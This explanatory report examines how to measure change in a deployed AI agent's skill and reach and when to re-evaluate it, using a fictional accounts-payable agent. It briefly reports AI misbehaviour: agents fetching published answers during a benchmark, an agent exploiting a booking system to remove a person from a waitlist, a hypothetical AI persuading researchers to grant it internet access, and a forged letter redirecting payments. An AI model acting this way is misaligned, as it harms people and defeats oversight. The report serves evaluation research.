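# Measuring how much a deployed AI agent's capabilities have changed, and when to evaluate it again

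## What can change in a deployed agent

An AI agent is a model together with what it needs to act over many steps: a scaffold (software that lets the model plan, call tools and continue from one step to the next), tools, memory, permissions and a computing budget. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents. Before deployment, the developer or the company deploying the agent usually evaluates it by giving it a set of tasks and scoring the results, which measures the agent as it was on the day of the test.

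After an agent is evaluated and deployed, its developer may replace the model with a newer one. An administrator may connect the agent to another system or expand what it is allowed to do in the systems it already uses. The agent may also accumulate notes from past work in its memory. At some point the old score no longer applies to the current agent, and the people responsible need a way to tell how much it has changed and whether to test it again.

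A deployed agent's skill and effective reach can both change. *Skill* is how difficult a task the agent can complete when it has the access the task needs. *Effective reach* is the set of outcomes the agent could bring about with its current skill, tools and permissions, including by combining them. For example, a bookkeeping agent may be excellent at working out whom to pay but unable to make payments because it has no link to a bank.

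### A fictional agent in accounts payable

Suppose a hypothetical agent works in accounts payable, the part of a company that pays suppliers' bills. It reads incoming invoices, matches them with purchase orders and drafts a list of payments. When a supplier writes with new bank details, the agent updates the supplier's record. It can check the payment system to see which bills the company has already paid, but a clerk schedules every payment.

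In January the company evaluates the agent on 200 tasks. In April the vendor replaces the model. In July the company lets the agent schedule payments itself. Nobody releases any further changes after that, but the agent keeps working, and by October it has accumulated many notes in its memory on particular suppliers and saved procedures for the awkward cases it has met.

No one can tell how much of January's result still holds in October without knowing exactly what the company tested in January. That requires a *configuration*, the full list of the agent's parts at one date. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) gives most of the entries. Under "identity conditions" it lists the system's name and version, its architecture and parameters, and whether someone has fine-tuned it. Under "operational context" it lists the means of access, settings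 such as temperature (which controls how random the output is), auxiliary tools, the inference budget and the hardware. It does not mention memory, which changes in October, or permissions, which change in July. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework for organisations that run agents, includes instructions and memory among an agent's components, and roles and access controls as part of its design.

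What counts as part of an agent is partly a convention. Counting only the model's parameters works well for comparing two models in a laboratory, but it implies that a deployed agent stays the same as long as its parameters do, even if its prompts or data change. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a January 2024 preprint from the London evaluation group Apollo Research, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues also include the prompts and retrieval databases (stores of text that the system can look things up in). They do so because a model may have no skill at attacking computer systems, but the system as a whole may acquire that skill if someone puts the documentation for attack software into its system prompt.

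The *baseline* is the configuration and results of the last full evaluation. For the invoice agent, these are January's list of parts and January's 200 results. A *trigger* is a stated condition that, once met, requires a new evaluation, such as "the vendor has replaced the model". People often confuse triggers with *capability thresholds*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR of policies from twelve AI developers, describes these thresholds as levels at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. A trigger requires only a new evaluation, which may well show that nothing important has changed.

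### Capability, performance, propensity and drift

Evaluators observe an agent's performance and use it to infer its capability. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report on how people might lose control of AI systems, define capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, with enough resources and the best possible elicitation. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a system's best performance. Performance is what the system actually does in a particular test. If the invoice agent works out a total correctly but writes it as "1.240,00", and the scoring program accepts only "1,240.00", the agent performs badly on that task even though its capability hasn't changed.

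*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faulty answer parsing as common causes of misleading failures. It therefore treats one failed item as an observation and infers capability only from consistent results across groups of similar items. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) formalizes a similar idea by counting a capability as present when the average score over many queries *q* and prompts *p*, written E[*m*(*q*, *p*)], stays significantly above a floor *τ* and holds up under small changes of wording. It also distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would need training to acquire.

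Latent capability makes change harder to measure. If the company's evaluators have become better at writing prompts by April, scores will rise even if the new model is no better than the old one. Sharkey and colleagues also point out that behavioural tests can show that a system is able to do something but cannot conclusively show that it is unable to. A January score is therefore closer to a lower bound on the agent's skill than to an estimate of it, unless lucky guesses or leaked answers inflated the score.

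*Propensity* is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. The invoice agent may be able to spot a duplicate invoice but still tend to approve duplicates from a long-standing supplier. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a system can assign staff to tasks optimally but favours one gender or age group, so its allocations are worse than it could make them.

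They also make the difference precise. With a capability, more is never worse: the probability of success only rises as ability rises. With a propensity there is an ideal band. An agent with too little risk aversion is reckless, and one with too much is paralysed. They model the probability of success as

*P* = *A* · σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − *θ*))

where *θ* is the strength of the system's propensity, *b*ₗ and *b*ᵤ are the lower and upper edges of the band that suits the task, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and *A* scales the peak to 1. The first σ climbs as *θ* passes the lower edge and the second drops as *θ* passes the upper one, which gives a hill. Push the upper edge off to infinity and the second σ becomes 1, leaving the ordinary rising curve for a capability.

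This matters for the April event because a new model can be as skilled as the old one and still behave differently. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found in their experiments that capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this improvement for the tendency to answer without knowing, on tests where half the questions could not be answered from the given text. An invoice agent faces that situation whenever an invoice lacks a purchase order and the agent should ask.

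The tools for measuring propensities are still rough. Romero and colleagues had one language model write test items for 28 propensities, each item with an intended band on a seven-level scale. Another model then judged each item's band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of items and differed by at most one level at each end on 83.2%.

*Drift* is a change in an agent's behaviour or performance over time, in either direction, whether or not its capability has changed. If the company's largest supplier redesigns its invoices and the agent starts misreading the tax line, its error rate rises, even though it would still do as well on January's invoices as it did in January. A large gain in capability can also occur without any visible drift. April's model might be able to handle far harder work than the old one, but if the daily invoices are routine and the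 old model already got nearly all of them right, the error rate will hardly change.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

So far "capability" has meant what a system can do under ideal conditions. A deployed agent works under particular conditions, so Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between kinds of capability. They start with the *affordance*, a resource or opportunity for acting that the environment gives the system, such as internet access or a payment account.

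*Absolute* capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to converse, even though nobody can talk to it until someone loads it onto a computer. *Contextual* capabilities are what the system could do with the affordances it has now. For a system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is an absolute capability but not a contextual one. *Reachable* capabilities include the contextual ones and add whatever the system could do with affordances it could eventually make available to itself from its current situation. The paper's example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, so it can find an online calculator and use that to get the sum.

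Giving a system more affordances expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but doesn't change its absolute capabilities.

Skill belongs with absolute capability, since it concerns what the agent can do once it has the access it needs. But absolute capabilities form a set and skill is a scale, so converting one to the other requires an unproven assumption. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that capability has many dimensions and that a "less capable" system may have learned things that a "more capable" one has not. They rely on the intuition that the better system can do almost everything the worse one can, and more.

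Effective reach includes the agent's contextual capabilities and those reachable ones it can get by chaining together tools and permissions it already holds, as in the calculator example. It excludes what the agent could do only after somebody granted it something new. The boundary is unclear when people are involved. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system whose only link to the world is a terminal for talking to researchers, and which uses the terminal to persuade them to give it internet access. If the agent is persuasive enough, that access is probably within its present reach.

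Effective reach also differs from the older terms in that it counts outcomes rather than behaviours. For example, writing a file is a behaviour, but it leads to a payment if another program collects files from that folder every night and pays whatever they list. Anyone assessing reach therefore has to know the agent's surroundings as well as the agent, so reach needs its own formal treatment.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Khoo and colleagues define capabilities as the actions a system can autonomously execute over the tools and resources it has access to, and they list "Business Transactions", which includes processing payments within authorised limits, as one of them. The invoice agent therefore gains a capability in July by their definition, while its absolute capabilities, as Sharkey and colleagues define them, do not change. Both usages are reasonable, but a sentence such as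 "the agent's capabilities have not changed since January" can be true under one and false under the other. This ambiguity is part of why nobody has agreed on a measure.

### April, July and October

The new model introduced in April changed the agent's skill, but nobody knows in which direction until someone tests it. It may be better at reading contracts and worse at reading bad scans, and its propensities may have shifted. The agent's reach may also have changed, even though its tools and permissions are the same, because reach depends on skill. An agent that used to lose track of a task after five steps may now complete fifteen, which would let it reach outcomes that take that many steps. Sharkey and colleagues expected something similar with scaffolds, which the systems of their day were too unreliable to use fully. They thought marginally greater absolute capabilities might vastly increase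 what a system could reach.

July is the cleanest of the events. Stix and colleagues separate affordances from permissions, which are the authorisations a system has to use its abilities through its affordances. A system may have the technical access to read posts on a social media site and lack permission to publish any. The invoice agent was in that position with the payment system, and in July the company granted the permission. If the evaluators ran January's tasks again the next day, the results would be the same apart from noise. (Strictly, if the company also added instructions for the payment tool to the agent's prompt, absolute capability moved a little, since prompts are part of the system.)

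The agent's reach, however, grew by more than the one new item on the list. Before July, it could already change a supplier's bank details, so a forged letter from a "supplier" could trick it into altering a record, but a clerk still had to handle the payment. Now the agent can alter the record and then schedule the payment itself. Neither permission looks alarming by itself, so a reviewer who approved them one at a time could easily miss what they allow together. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, draws a related distinction between the action a model selects and the permission the system finally exercises. A single click requires almost no skill, but it can confirm an irreversible transfer.

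October is harder to assess because nobody replaced the model or granted the agent anything, yet it differs from July's. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent's capability depends on its whole lifecycle, including its memory, rather than being a fixed property of the underlying model. Under Sharkey and colleagues' definitions, changing a retrieval database also changes absolute capability, and the invoice agent's memory works like such a database. The agent's skill has therefore probably changed. A saved procedure for splitting one bill between two departments can let it complete a task every time that it used to fail. Skill can also fall if the agent has saved a wrong rule and now follows it.

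The agent's reach may also have grown without any change in its permissions. Suppose one of the agent's notes records that the warehouse manager approves any purchase order that arrives late on a Friday. The agent now has a reliable way to get an approval it cannot give itself.

Sharkey and colleagues want auditing repeated whenever a retrieval database changes. They acknowledge that auditors can check a database once if it is built in advance and not changed afterward, but would have to check constantly if the system builds it while working. The April and July changes each have a date and a decision on record. The October change has neither, and a company that re-evaluates only at releases would not test for it.

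## Why no measure has been agreed

No standard measure of change exists with which the company could score its invoice agent in April, July and October and compare the results. The best evidence for this is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with more than 250 participants, including AI developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators. Participants complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". They wanted "deviation thresholds", which set how far a system can depart from a baseline before a review is prompted, though one question raised was whether anyone had established baselines. The report lists as open questions whether existing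 metrics are enough and what should trigger a re-evaluation.

The workshops took place in April and May 2025 and the literature search ended that June, so the evidence is older than the publication date suggests. It also covers declines in capability more than gains. Rao and colleagues treat drift together with "performance degradation", and one participant asked how to detect when a model "becomes stale". Decline produces errors and complaints, but a gain in skill may not show in routine work.

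A second group of more than 40 experts, who met in October 2025 at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, reached similar conclusions about agents in particular. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), an account of the meeting, reports no consensus even on what an AI agent is. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, notes the same lack of agreement among those who write standards. Tabassi and colleagues add that a single accuracy score on a fixed test cannot capture how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs and environments. They describe methods for evaluating drift over long periods as largely unexplored.

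Since those workshops, standards bodies have worked mostly on other questions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) gives guidance on applying an established series of software-testing standards to AI systems, and ISO is publishing a companion document on verification and validation. China issued seven national standards for connecting agents in June 2026. 赵 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, reported that they cover matters such as identity, discovery and tool calls. One of the seven is about describing an agent, apparently so that other systems can find it.

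Singapore's starter kit for testing agents, launched in October 2026, comes closer. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*, the kit checks which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it respected its permissions. A company that ran those checks on its invoice agent in June and again in August would have two sets of findings, but no scale for measuring the difference between them.

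NIST's own later work is still partly in draft. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on guidance that covers both agents and models, says consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST is also taking comments until February 2027 on a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers how much AI adds to what people can do. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.) In October 2026 NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* lists "privilege creep" among the threats they address, which is close to what happened to the invoice agent in July. The principles call for minimal, revocable access, which would limit an agent's reach without measuring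 it.

### What a usable measure would need

In 2024 METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful tasks on its own. In it, METR asked for a "continuous and 'evenly-spaced' metric of dangerous capabilities" in place of a single pass mark. On an evenly spaced metric, a rise of a given size has the same significance anywhere on the scale. Raw percentages are not evenly spaced in this sense. METR accepts that going from 0% to 10% success on a task should count for more than going from 70% to 80%. With an evenly spaced metric, a developer could forecast capability and see how close it was to needing stronger safeguards.

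METR's requirements, extended to a deployed agent whose tools and permissions change, come to this:

- The measure has a fixed unit, so that one point means the same in October as in January.
- Scores stay comparable when the vendor replaces the model or the evaluators replace some of the tests.
- The result responds to new tools and permissions as well as to new skill.
- A given score has a known relation to the probability or size of harm.
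- The people responsible can afford to take the measurement as often as the agent changes.
- A developer cannot easily produce the score it wants.

The requirement about tools and permissions is the main addition to METR's list. Without it, July's change would not register.

Cost alone rules out many possible measures. METR designed its protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars, and estimated that a laboratory running ten such evaluations a year might spend $20 million. A developer of frontier models can consider spending that much, but a company that uses an agent to pay suppliers cannot, and its agent may change every week. METR hoped for cheaper tests whose results had a roughly known relation to those of the full evaluations, so that evaluators could reserve the expensive version for high-stakes cases.

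Vendors may game a measure when its result has consequences for them. Tabassi and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A vendor that must pay for a full evaluation whenever its agent has changed by ten points has a reason to find a change of nine. Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train an agent to the test. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But METR did not consider secret tasks a high priority, because a developer that wants a low score can put little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities. When measuring change, someone therefore has to check that evaluators tried as hard with the new version as with the old.

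### Weights and exhausted tests

Some of an agent's abilities can improve while others get worse. Suppose April's model lowers the invoice agent's success on bad scans from 90% to 80% and raises its success on contracts from 60% to 75%. With equal weights, the average rises from 75% to 77.5%. If the company weights by volume, and nine documents in ten are scans, the average falls from 87% to 79.5%. The average rises if scans get less than 60% of the weight and falls if they get more.

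The data don't determine which weighting is right. Weighting by volume makes sense to a manager who wants the invoices done, but a security officer might put most of the weight on an ability that the agent never needs in its daily work.

METR's own score also depends on such choices. It sorts tasks by how long they take a person, from one minute to 256 hours, into seven levels that each span a factor of four. Evaluators average the agent's success rates within each level and add the seven averages to get a total *L*. They then convert the total into a length of task in hours:

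*H* = 4^*L* / 60

An agent with success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and zero on the last two has *L* ≈ 3.3 and *H* ≈ 1.7 hours. Each level carries the same weight however many tasks it contains, so adding tasks should not shift the score. This makes scores somewhat easier to compare. But METR puts making a phishing site in the same level as working out an unknown function from its behaviour, so an agent that gained one of those abilities and lost the other could keep the same score. METR acknowledges that its scheme leaves out how relevant each task is to risk, and that human hours are not a great measure of how difficult a task is for a model.

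Tests also can show little further improvement once an agent solves nearly every task. An agent that already solves 196 of 200 tasks can gain at most four more, however much it improves. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the industry body's member AI developers, describes the usual remedy of writing harder variants or finding new tasks. The new test can show further gains, but its results can't be compared with the old ones unless some method puts both tests on a common scale, as item response theory and time horizons attempt to do.

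Harder questions do not help measure a new kind of ability. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of computer use, which a model may gain while appearing less capable on traditional benchmarks. In such cases, the Forum's members ask specialists to judge whether the new ability changes the risk. That judgement may well be sound, but it does not express the size of the change in any unit.

### The same model in different surroundings

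The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model performs differently on the same test with and without internet access. A model that fails with today's tools may also pass with tools released later. Memory also causes variation. Tabassi and colleagues note that agents that adapt to their users can behave quite differently depending on their history. Two companies could deploy the invoice agent on the same day with the same model and permissions, and have agents with different abilities by October.

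This puts two of the requirements in conflict. If evaluators give every agent the same tools and a blank memory, they can compare results across versions and companies, but those results would not reflect what changed in July or October. If they instead test the agent as deployed, with its real permissions and notes, the result applies to only one company. Rao and colleagues found practitioners facing this problem. One said they could not build monitoring tools that would work for all uses because there was no standard logic for metrics across them.

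Leaving permissions out matters more than it used to. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that, between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of tools agents use that take action, such as editing files, running code or carrying out financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65%.

### Too few recorded harms

Showing that a ten-point rise in a test score doubles the risk would require observing agents at both scores and counting the harm, which public records don't allow. Rao and colleagues report that incident databases each use their own criteria and depend heavily on news coverage, and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. The Straits Times describes a typical entry, in which an agent in Australia was asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting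 list. The story doesn't include the agent's score on any test or the number of equally capable agents that booked a class without incident, both of which are needed to relate scores to risk.

A company's own records are usually too short to show how likely a serious failure is. By October, the invoice agent has been scheduling payments for three months. If it has made no fraudulent payment in that time, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of one in any month is below about 63%, because an agent with a 63% monthly chance would still have about a 5% chance of going three months without one. A longer record would narrow the range only if the agent stayed the same, but its memory keeps changing.

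Without an agreed measure, evaluators rely on judgement. The Frontier Model Forum describes using human experts as a reference point, on the assumption that a novice who still performs well below expert level with a model's help poses little added risk. METR said in 2024 that it had no general mapping from scores to safeguards that it felt able to defend. It offered only a deliberately cautious threshold, saying that a system scoring below one hour seemed unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 0.1%. This threshold is useful for ruling out danger in weak systems, but much less useful for deciding how much a stronger system's capabilities may change before it is tested again.

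### Nobody sees the whole agent

In the invoice example, the vendor knows that it replaced the model in April and how the new one performed in the vendor's tests. The company knows what it permitted in July and can read the agent's notes. The firm that runs the payment system sees the transactions but not the reasoning behind them. A measure covering both skill and reach needs information from all three.

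Sharing this information is difficult even for parties that want to. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that the company cannot legally pass on, and that vendors may treat details of the model as trade secrets. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for agents' records, which would list which model ran, what tools it called and what data it accessed. An agent's permissions are also hard to establish. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* covers a World Bank specialist's assessment of the systems that governments would need before letting agents act for people. She rated the ability to authenticate the person who approves an action as strong, but the ability to confirm that the action falls within the agent's authority as "to be built".

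Meanwhile, each party measures what it can observe. Participants in the NIST workshops called this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good. A vendor will tend to report model scores, and a company will tend to report error rates, whether or not those measures capture the important change.

### One number or a profile

Some of these difficulties come from wanting a single number. Tabassi and colleagues favour describing AI systems along several dimensions, such as autonomy, learning capacity and goal-directedness. METR published a single score but wanted eventually to replace it with separate levels for different risks, such as social engineering and software development.

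A single combined score can mislead, as one of METR's own examples shows. An imaginary agent succeeds at 70% of tasks that take several minutes, 50% of those that take a few hours and 20% of those that take a month. Its combined score is 2.8 hours, which makes the agent look fairly modest even though it completes a fifth of the month-long tasks. METR says that evaluators should treat such an unusual pattern as a red flag and assume that the combined score is misleading. It also warns that a system could be very dangerous without reaching any threshold in METR's tests, for instance if it were extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using computers.

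A profile avoids hiding such things, but the company still has to decide whether to test again, and the answer is yes or no. If every line of the profile stays level or falls, the decision is easy. Usually some rise and others fall. The company could set a limit for each line and re-evaluate when any line exceeds its own. Write Δ*ᵢ* for the rise on line *i* and *cᵢ* for its limit. The rule is then to test again when

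max(Δ*ᵢ* / *cᵢ*) > 1

which is a single number compared with a threshold. The limits now do the work that the weights did before: halving the limit for contracts makes contracts matter twice as much. Choosing a profile therefore doesn't spare anyone the argument over what matters.

Taking the largest value also makes the measure much noisier and lets one memorized task distort it, which is why METR preferred averages. If each of ten independent lines had a 5% chance of crossing its limit through noise alone, the company would get a false alarm in about 40% of comparisons.

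A profile of separate ability scores, each with a written limit, is better than an average for deciding when to evaluate an agent again. The profile can raise false alarms, which lead to unnecessary evaluations, but the company can reduce their number by setting fewer limits or repeating a doubtful test. In an average, small losses elsewhere can offset a large gain in one dangerous ability, and repeating the test will not reveal the gain. The average is still useful for following a trend, because a forecast needs one quantity to plot against time.

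## Recording the baseline and each change to it

Suppose the invoice agent completes 150 of its 200 tasks in January and 162 in October. The six-point rise could come from April's model or from the notes in the agent's memory. It could also come from a longer time limit, a less strict scoring program, or evaluators who have learned how to prompt the agent. The company can tell these causes apart only if its January record covers all of them.

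### What the record holds

A configuration describes the agent but not the test. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that prompt formats, inference settings and the starting state of the test environment are also part of what an evaluation measures. Adding these three items, the scoring rule and the evaluators' effort to the configuration gives a record with nine entries.

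| Entry | What the company writes down | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier, date, any fine-tuning | A gain from April's model passes for a gain from memory |
| Scaffold | Release number, prompts, output limits, handling of long histories | A technical limit looks like a lack of skill |
| Tools | Each tool, its version and its interface | A better document reader looks like a better model |
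| Permissions | What the agent may do in each system | July's change leaves no trace, because scores stay the same |
| Memory | A full copy from the day of the test | Nobody can rerun January's agent or isolate the effect of its notes |
| Reasoning budget | Effort setting, tokens used, time limits, attempts per task | More computing passes for more skill |
| Test set | The tasks, their starting files, network access | An easier set of tasks looks like progress |
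| Scoring rule | The program, its version, the weights, the agent's raw outputs | A more lenient scorer produces a gain |
| Elicitation effort | Hours spent, prompts tried, who tried them | Better evaluators look like a better agent |

The raw outputs are worth their storage cost because they let the company apply October's scoring program to January's answers.

Missing entries in the record can cause errors larger than the change evaluators hope to measure. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds (also called harnesses) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to open-source software. In early runs with web access, 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub. An evaluator who recorded the name of the test but not the network setting could have mistaken these fetched repairs for skill. Liu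 and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

They also found that one model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 8 to 9 points lower in the OpenCode scaffold than in the other two. The gap was associated with responses that hit the output limit, because OpenCode does not continue those responses. They cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

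The baseline should also include at least one rerun with nothing changed, to show how much the score varies by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks in Liu and Han's experiment, about 13% of outcomes typically differed between two such runs. At the same rate, 26 of the invoice agent's 200 tasks would flip. If each flip were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net change would have a standard deviation of √26 ≈ 5.1 tasks, so about 95% of reruns would land within ten tasks, or five points, of the first run. October's rise of twelve tasks is only just outside that range. Averaging two runs at each date would narrow the range to about three and a half points either way.

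An agent's average score can also stay steady between runs while its scores on individual tasks vary. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, reports three runs of one agent with an identical setup. The mean scores differed by at most 0.4 points, but scores on individual tasks changed by an average of 5.9 points between two runs. A company that sets a limit for each ability therefore needs to measure the noise in each ability's score rather than rely on the noise in the total.

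### How visible each change is

An announced release, like April's, comes with a date and usually a version number, but releases can be too frequent to follow. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) counted the releases of five scaffolds for coding agents and found between 1.5 and 18 a week, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. A company can pin a version, keeping one release until it decides to switch, and record each switch.

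A provider can also change a model or its default settings without changing the model's name. None of the three scaffolds that Liu and Han tested sends sampling settings such as temperature to the model, so the provider's defaults apply. If the provider changed a default, the agent would behave differently even though the company had not changed any files. The company can log any version identifier returned with each response, but only repeated tests will reveal an update that doesn't change the identifier.

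The company makes configuration edits itself, so it can record them automatically. It can, for example, store a hash of each file, a short code that changes whenever the file does. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) recommends hashing every version of an agent before testing it. But if the permission changed in July is stored in the payment system's settings, a hash of the agent's files won't show the change, so the record has to include data from that system too.

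Accumulated memory, as in October, is the least visible change. It can include procedures that the agent has saved. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such procedures, calls them "agentic skills", though they are only one source of an agent's overall skill. Each consists of a condition for using it, a set of steps, a condition for stopping and an interface through which the agent calls it.

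More saved procedures do not necessarily make an agent better. Jiang and colleagues cite the SkillsBench benchmark, where human-curated procedures raised success rates by 16.2 points on average, while procedures that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3. The number of procedures the invoice agent has saved would therefore be a poor measure of how its skill has changed. The company can instead run October's tests twice, once with October's memory and once with January's copy, keeping everything else the same. The record should also include the source of each procedure, since agents can acquire them from outside. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious procedures in a major marketplace for agents.

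### Compute-equivalent gain

An agent can improve a great deal without anyone retraining its model from scratch. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it to reason step by step, and generating many answers and choosing the best. Some of these involve extra training, but typically less than 1% as much as the original training. Because the underlying studies used different tests, Davidson and colleagues converted every improvement into a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement.

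To calculate it, take a model trained with compute *C* and measure its score on a test. Then add the enhancement and measure the new score, *p*\*. Next, estimate *C*′, the compute needed to train a model that would reach *p*\* without the enhancement. The gain is

CEG = *C*′ / *C*

In both cases the developer should have trained the model as efficiently as possible, so that the ratio does not reflect wasted compute.

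Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. Usually they could give only a lower bound, by finding a small enhanced model that outscored a larger plain one. Their figures describe the models of 2020 to 2023:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | more than 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
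| Step-by-step reasoning | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | more than 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | more than 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Further training on cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science tests, more than 67 on maths | about 10% | 1 |

Where they had too few models for a direct comparison, they assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If ten times more compute adds *b* points, an enhancement that adds Δ points has

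CEG = 10^(Δ/*b*)

Because *b* is in the exponent, small errors in it change the estimated gain a lot. On a question-answering test, LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent scaffold. Davidson and colleagues estimated *b* as 15 from only two models, which gave a gain of about 400. The gain would be about 90 if *b* were 20, and about 8,000 if *b* were 10. They called their estimate of 400 very uncertain and thought some of their other estimates were implausibly high.

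The unit doesn't apply when no amount of training would help. A model with no web browser cannot browse, however much compute went into it, so Davidson and colleagues considered it inappropriate to compare an agent with a larger plain model on such tasks. The unit doesn't apply to the invoice agent's new permission in July either, because no larger model could have scheduled a payment without it. A gain of 5 on one test doesn't mean an enhancement is as useful overall as five times the compute, since most enhancements help only in some areas.

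Compute-equivalent gain works best for researchers who can train the comparison models themselves. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes such an experiment, which used a small version of GPT-2 to measure improvements in training algorithms. A company that rents its model can't do this and usually doesn't know *C*. For the invoice agent the 2023 figures are mainly a reason to record scaffolds, tools and budgets as carefully as the model. (Effective compute, on which some developers have based triggers, rests on the same idea.)

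### Gains from scaffolds and inference in 2026

Recent studies give different estimates of how much a scaffold adds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of coding tasks in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing one scaffold setting raised GPT-4o's success rate on simulated retail customer-service tasks from 40% to 67%. That test had only 15 tasks, each attempted once, so the difference is four tasks.

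Liu and Han doubted such figures because most come from single runs. When they compared each scaffold swap with an unchanged rerun, the swap changed the outcome of about as many tasks as the rerun did. No scaffold was best for every model. On a set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models. *InfoOrgBench* found a similarly small effect. Its scaffolds changed the average score by between −0.7 and +0.6 points, while scores across its models spanned 27.2 points.

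The disagreement is partly due to different test conditions. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a coding agent a context window (the amount of text the model can read at once) of only 20,480 tokens. One version of the scaffold kept the whole history in order. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With the same model, the first version completely solved 43 of 169 tasks and the second solved 72. The second version also did better with three other models. Managing the context well helps less when the window is larger.

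Better models may also need less help. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) proposes that developers now train models to do much of what scaffolds used to handle, such as recovering from a failed step or stopping at the right time. *PATS* (2026) offers some support. It gave one model the same library of procedures at five points in its training. The relative gain in success was 37.8% at the start, 49.0% after ten training steps and 3.5% after forty, though each measurement used only about 30 tasks.

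Training may not reproduce all of a scaffold's benefits, though. In experiments for *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), models trained to imitate a scaffolded model of the same size performed worse than that model. Larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap.

The effect of changing the model can also depend on the scaffold, and vice versa, so a company that changes both at once will struggle to explain the result. On Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 22 in mini-SWE-agent and 19 in OpenCode. Its successor, V4.1-Flash, solved 21 and 20 in two runs in mini-SWE-agent. Either change alone looks slightly harmful, though both drops are small enough to be noise. With both changes, V4.1-Flash in OpenCode solved 27 in each of two runs.

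*MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a way to separate these effects. It splits each score *y* into parts:

*y* = *μ* + *α*ₘ + *β*ₕ + *γ*ₘₕ + *ε*

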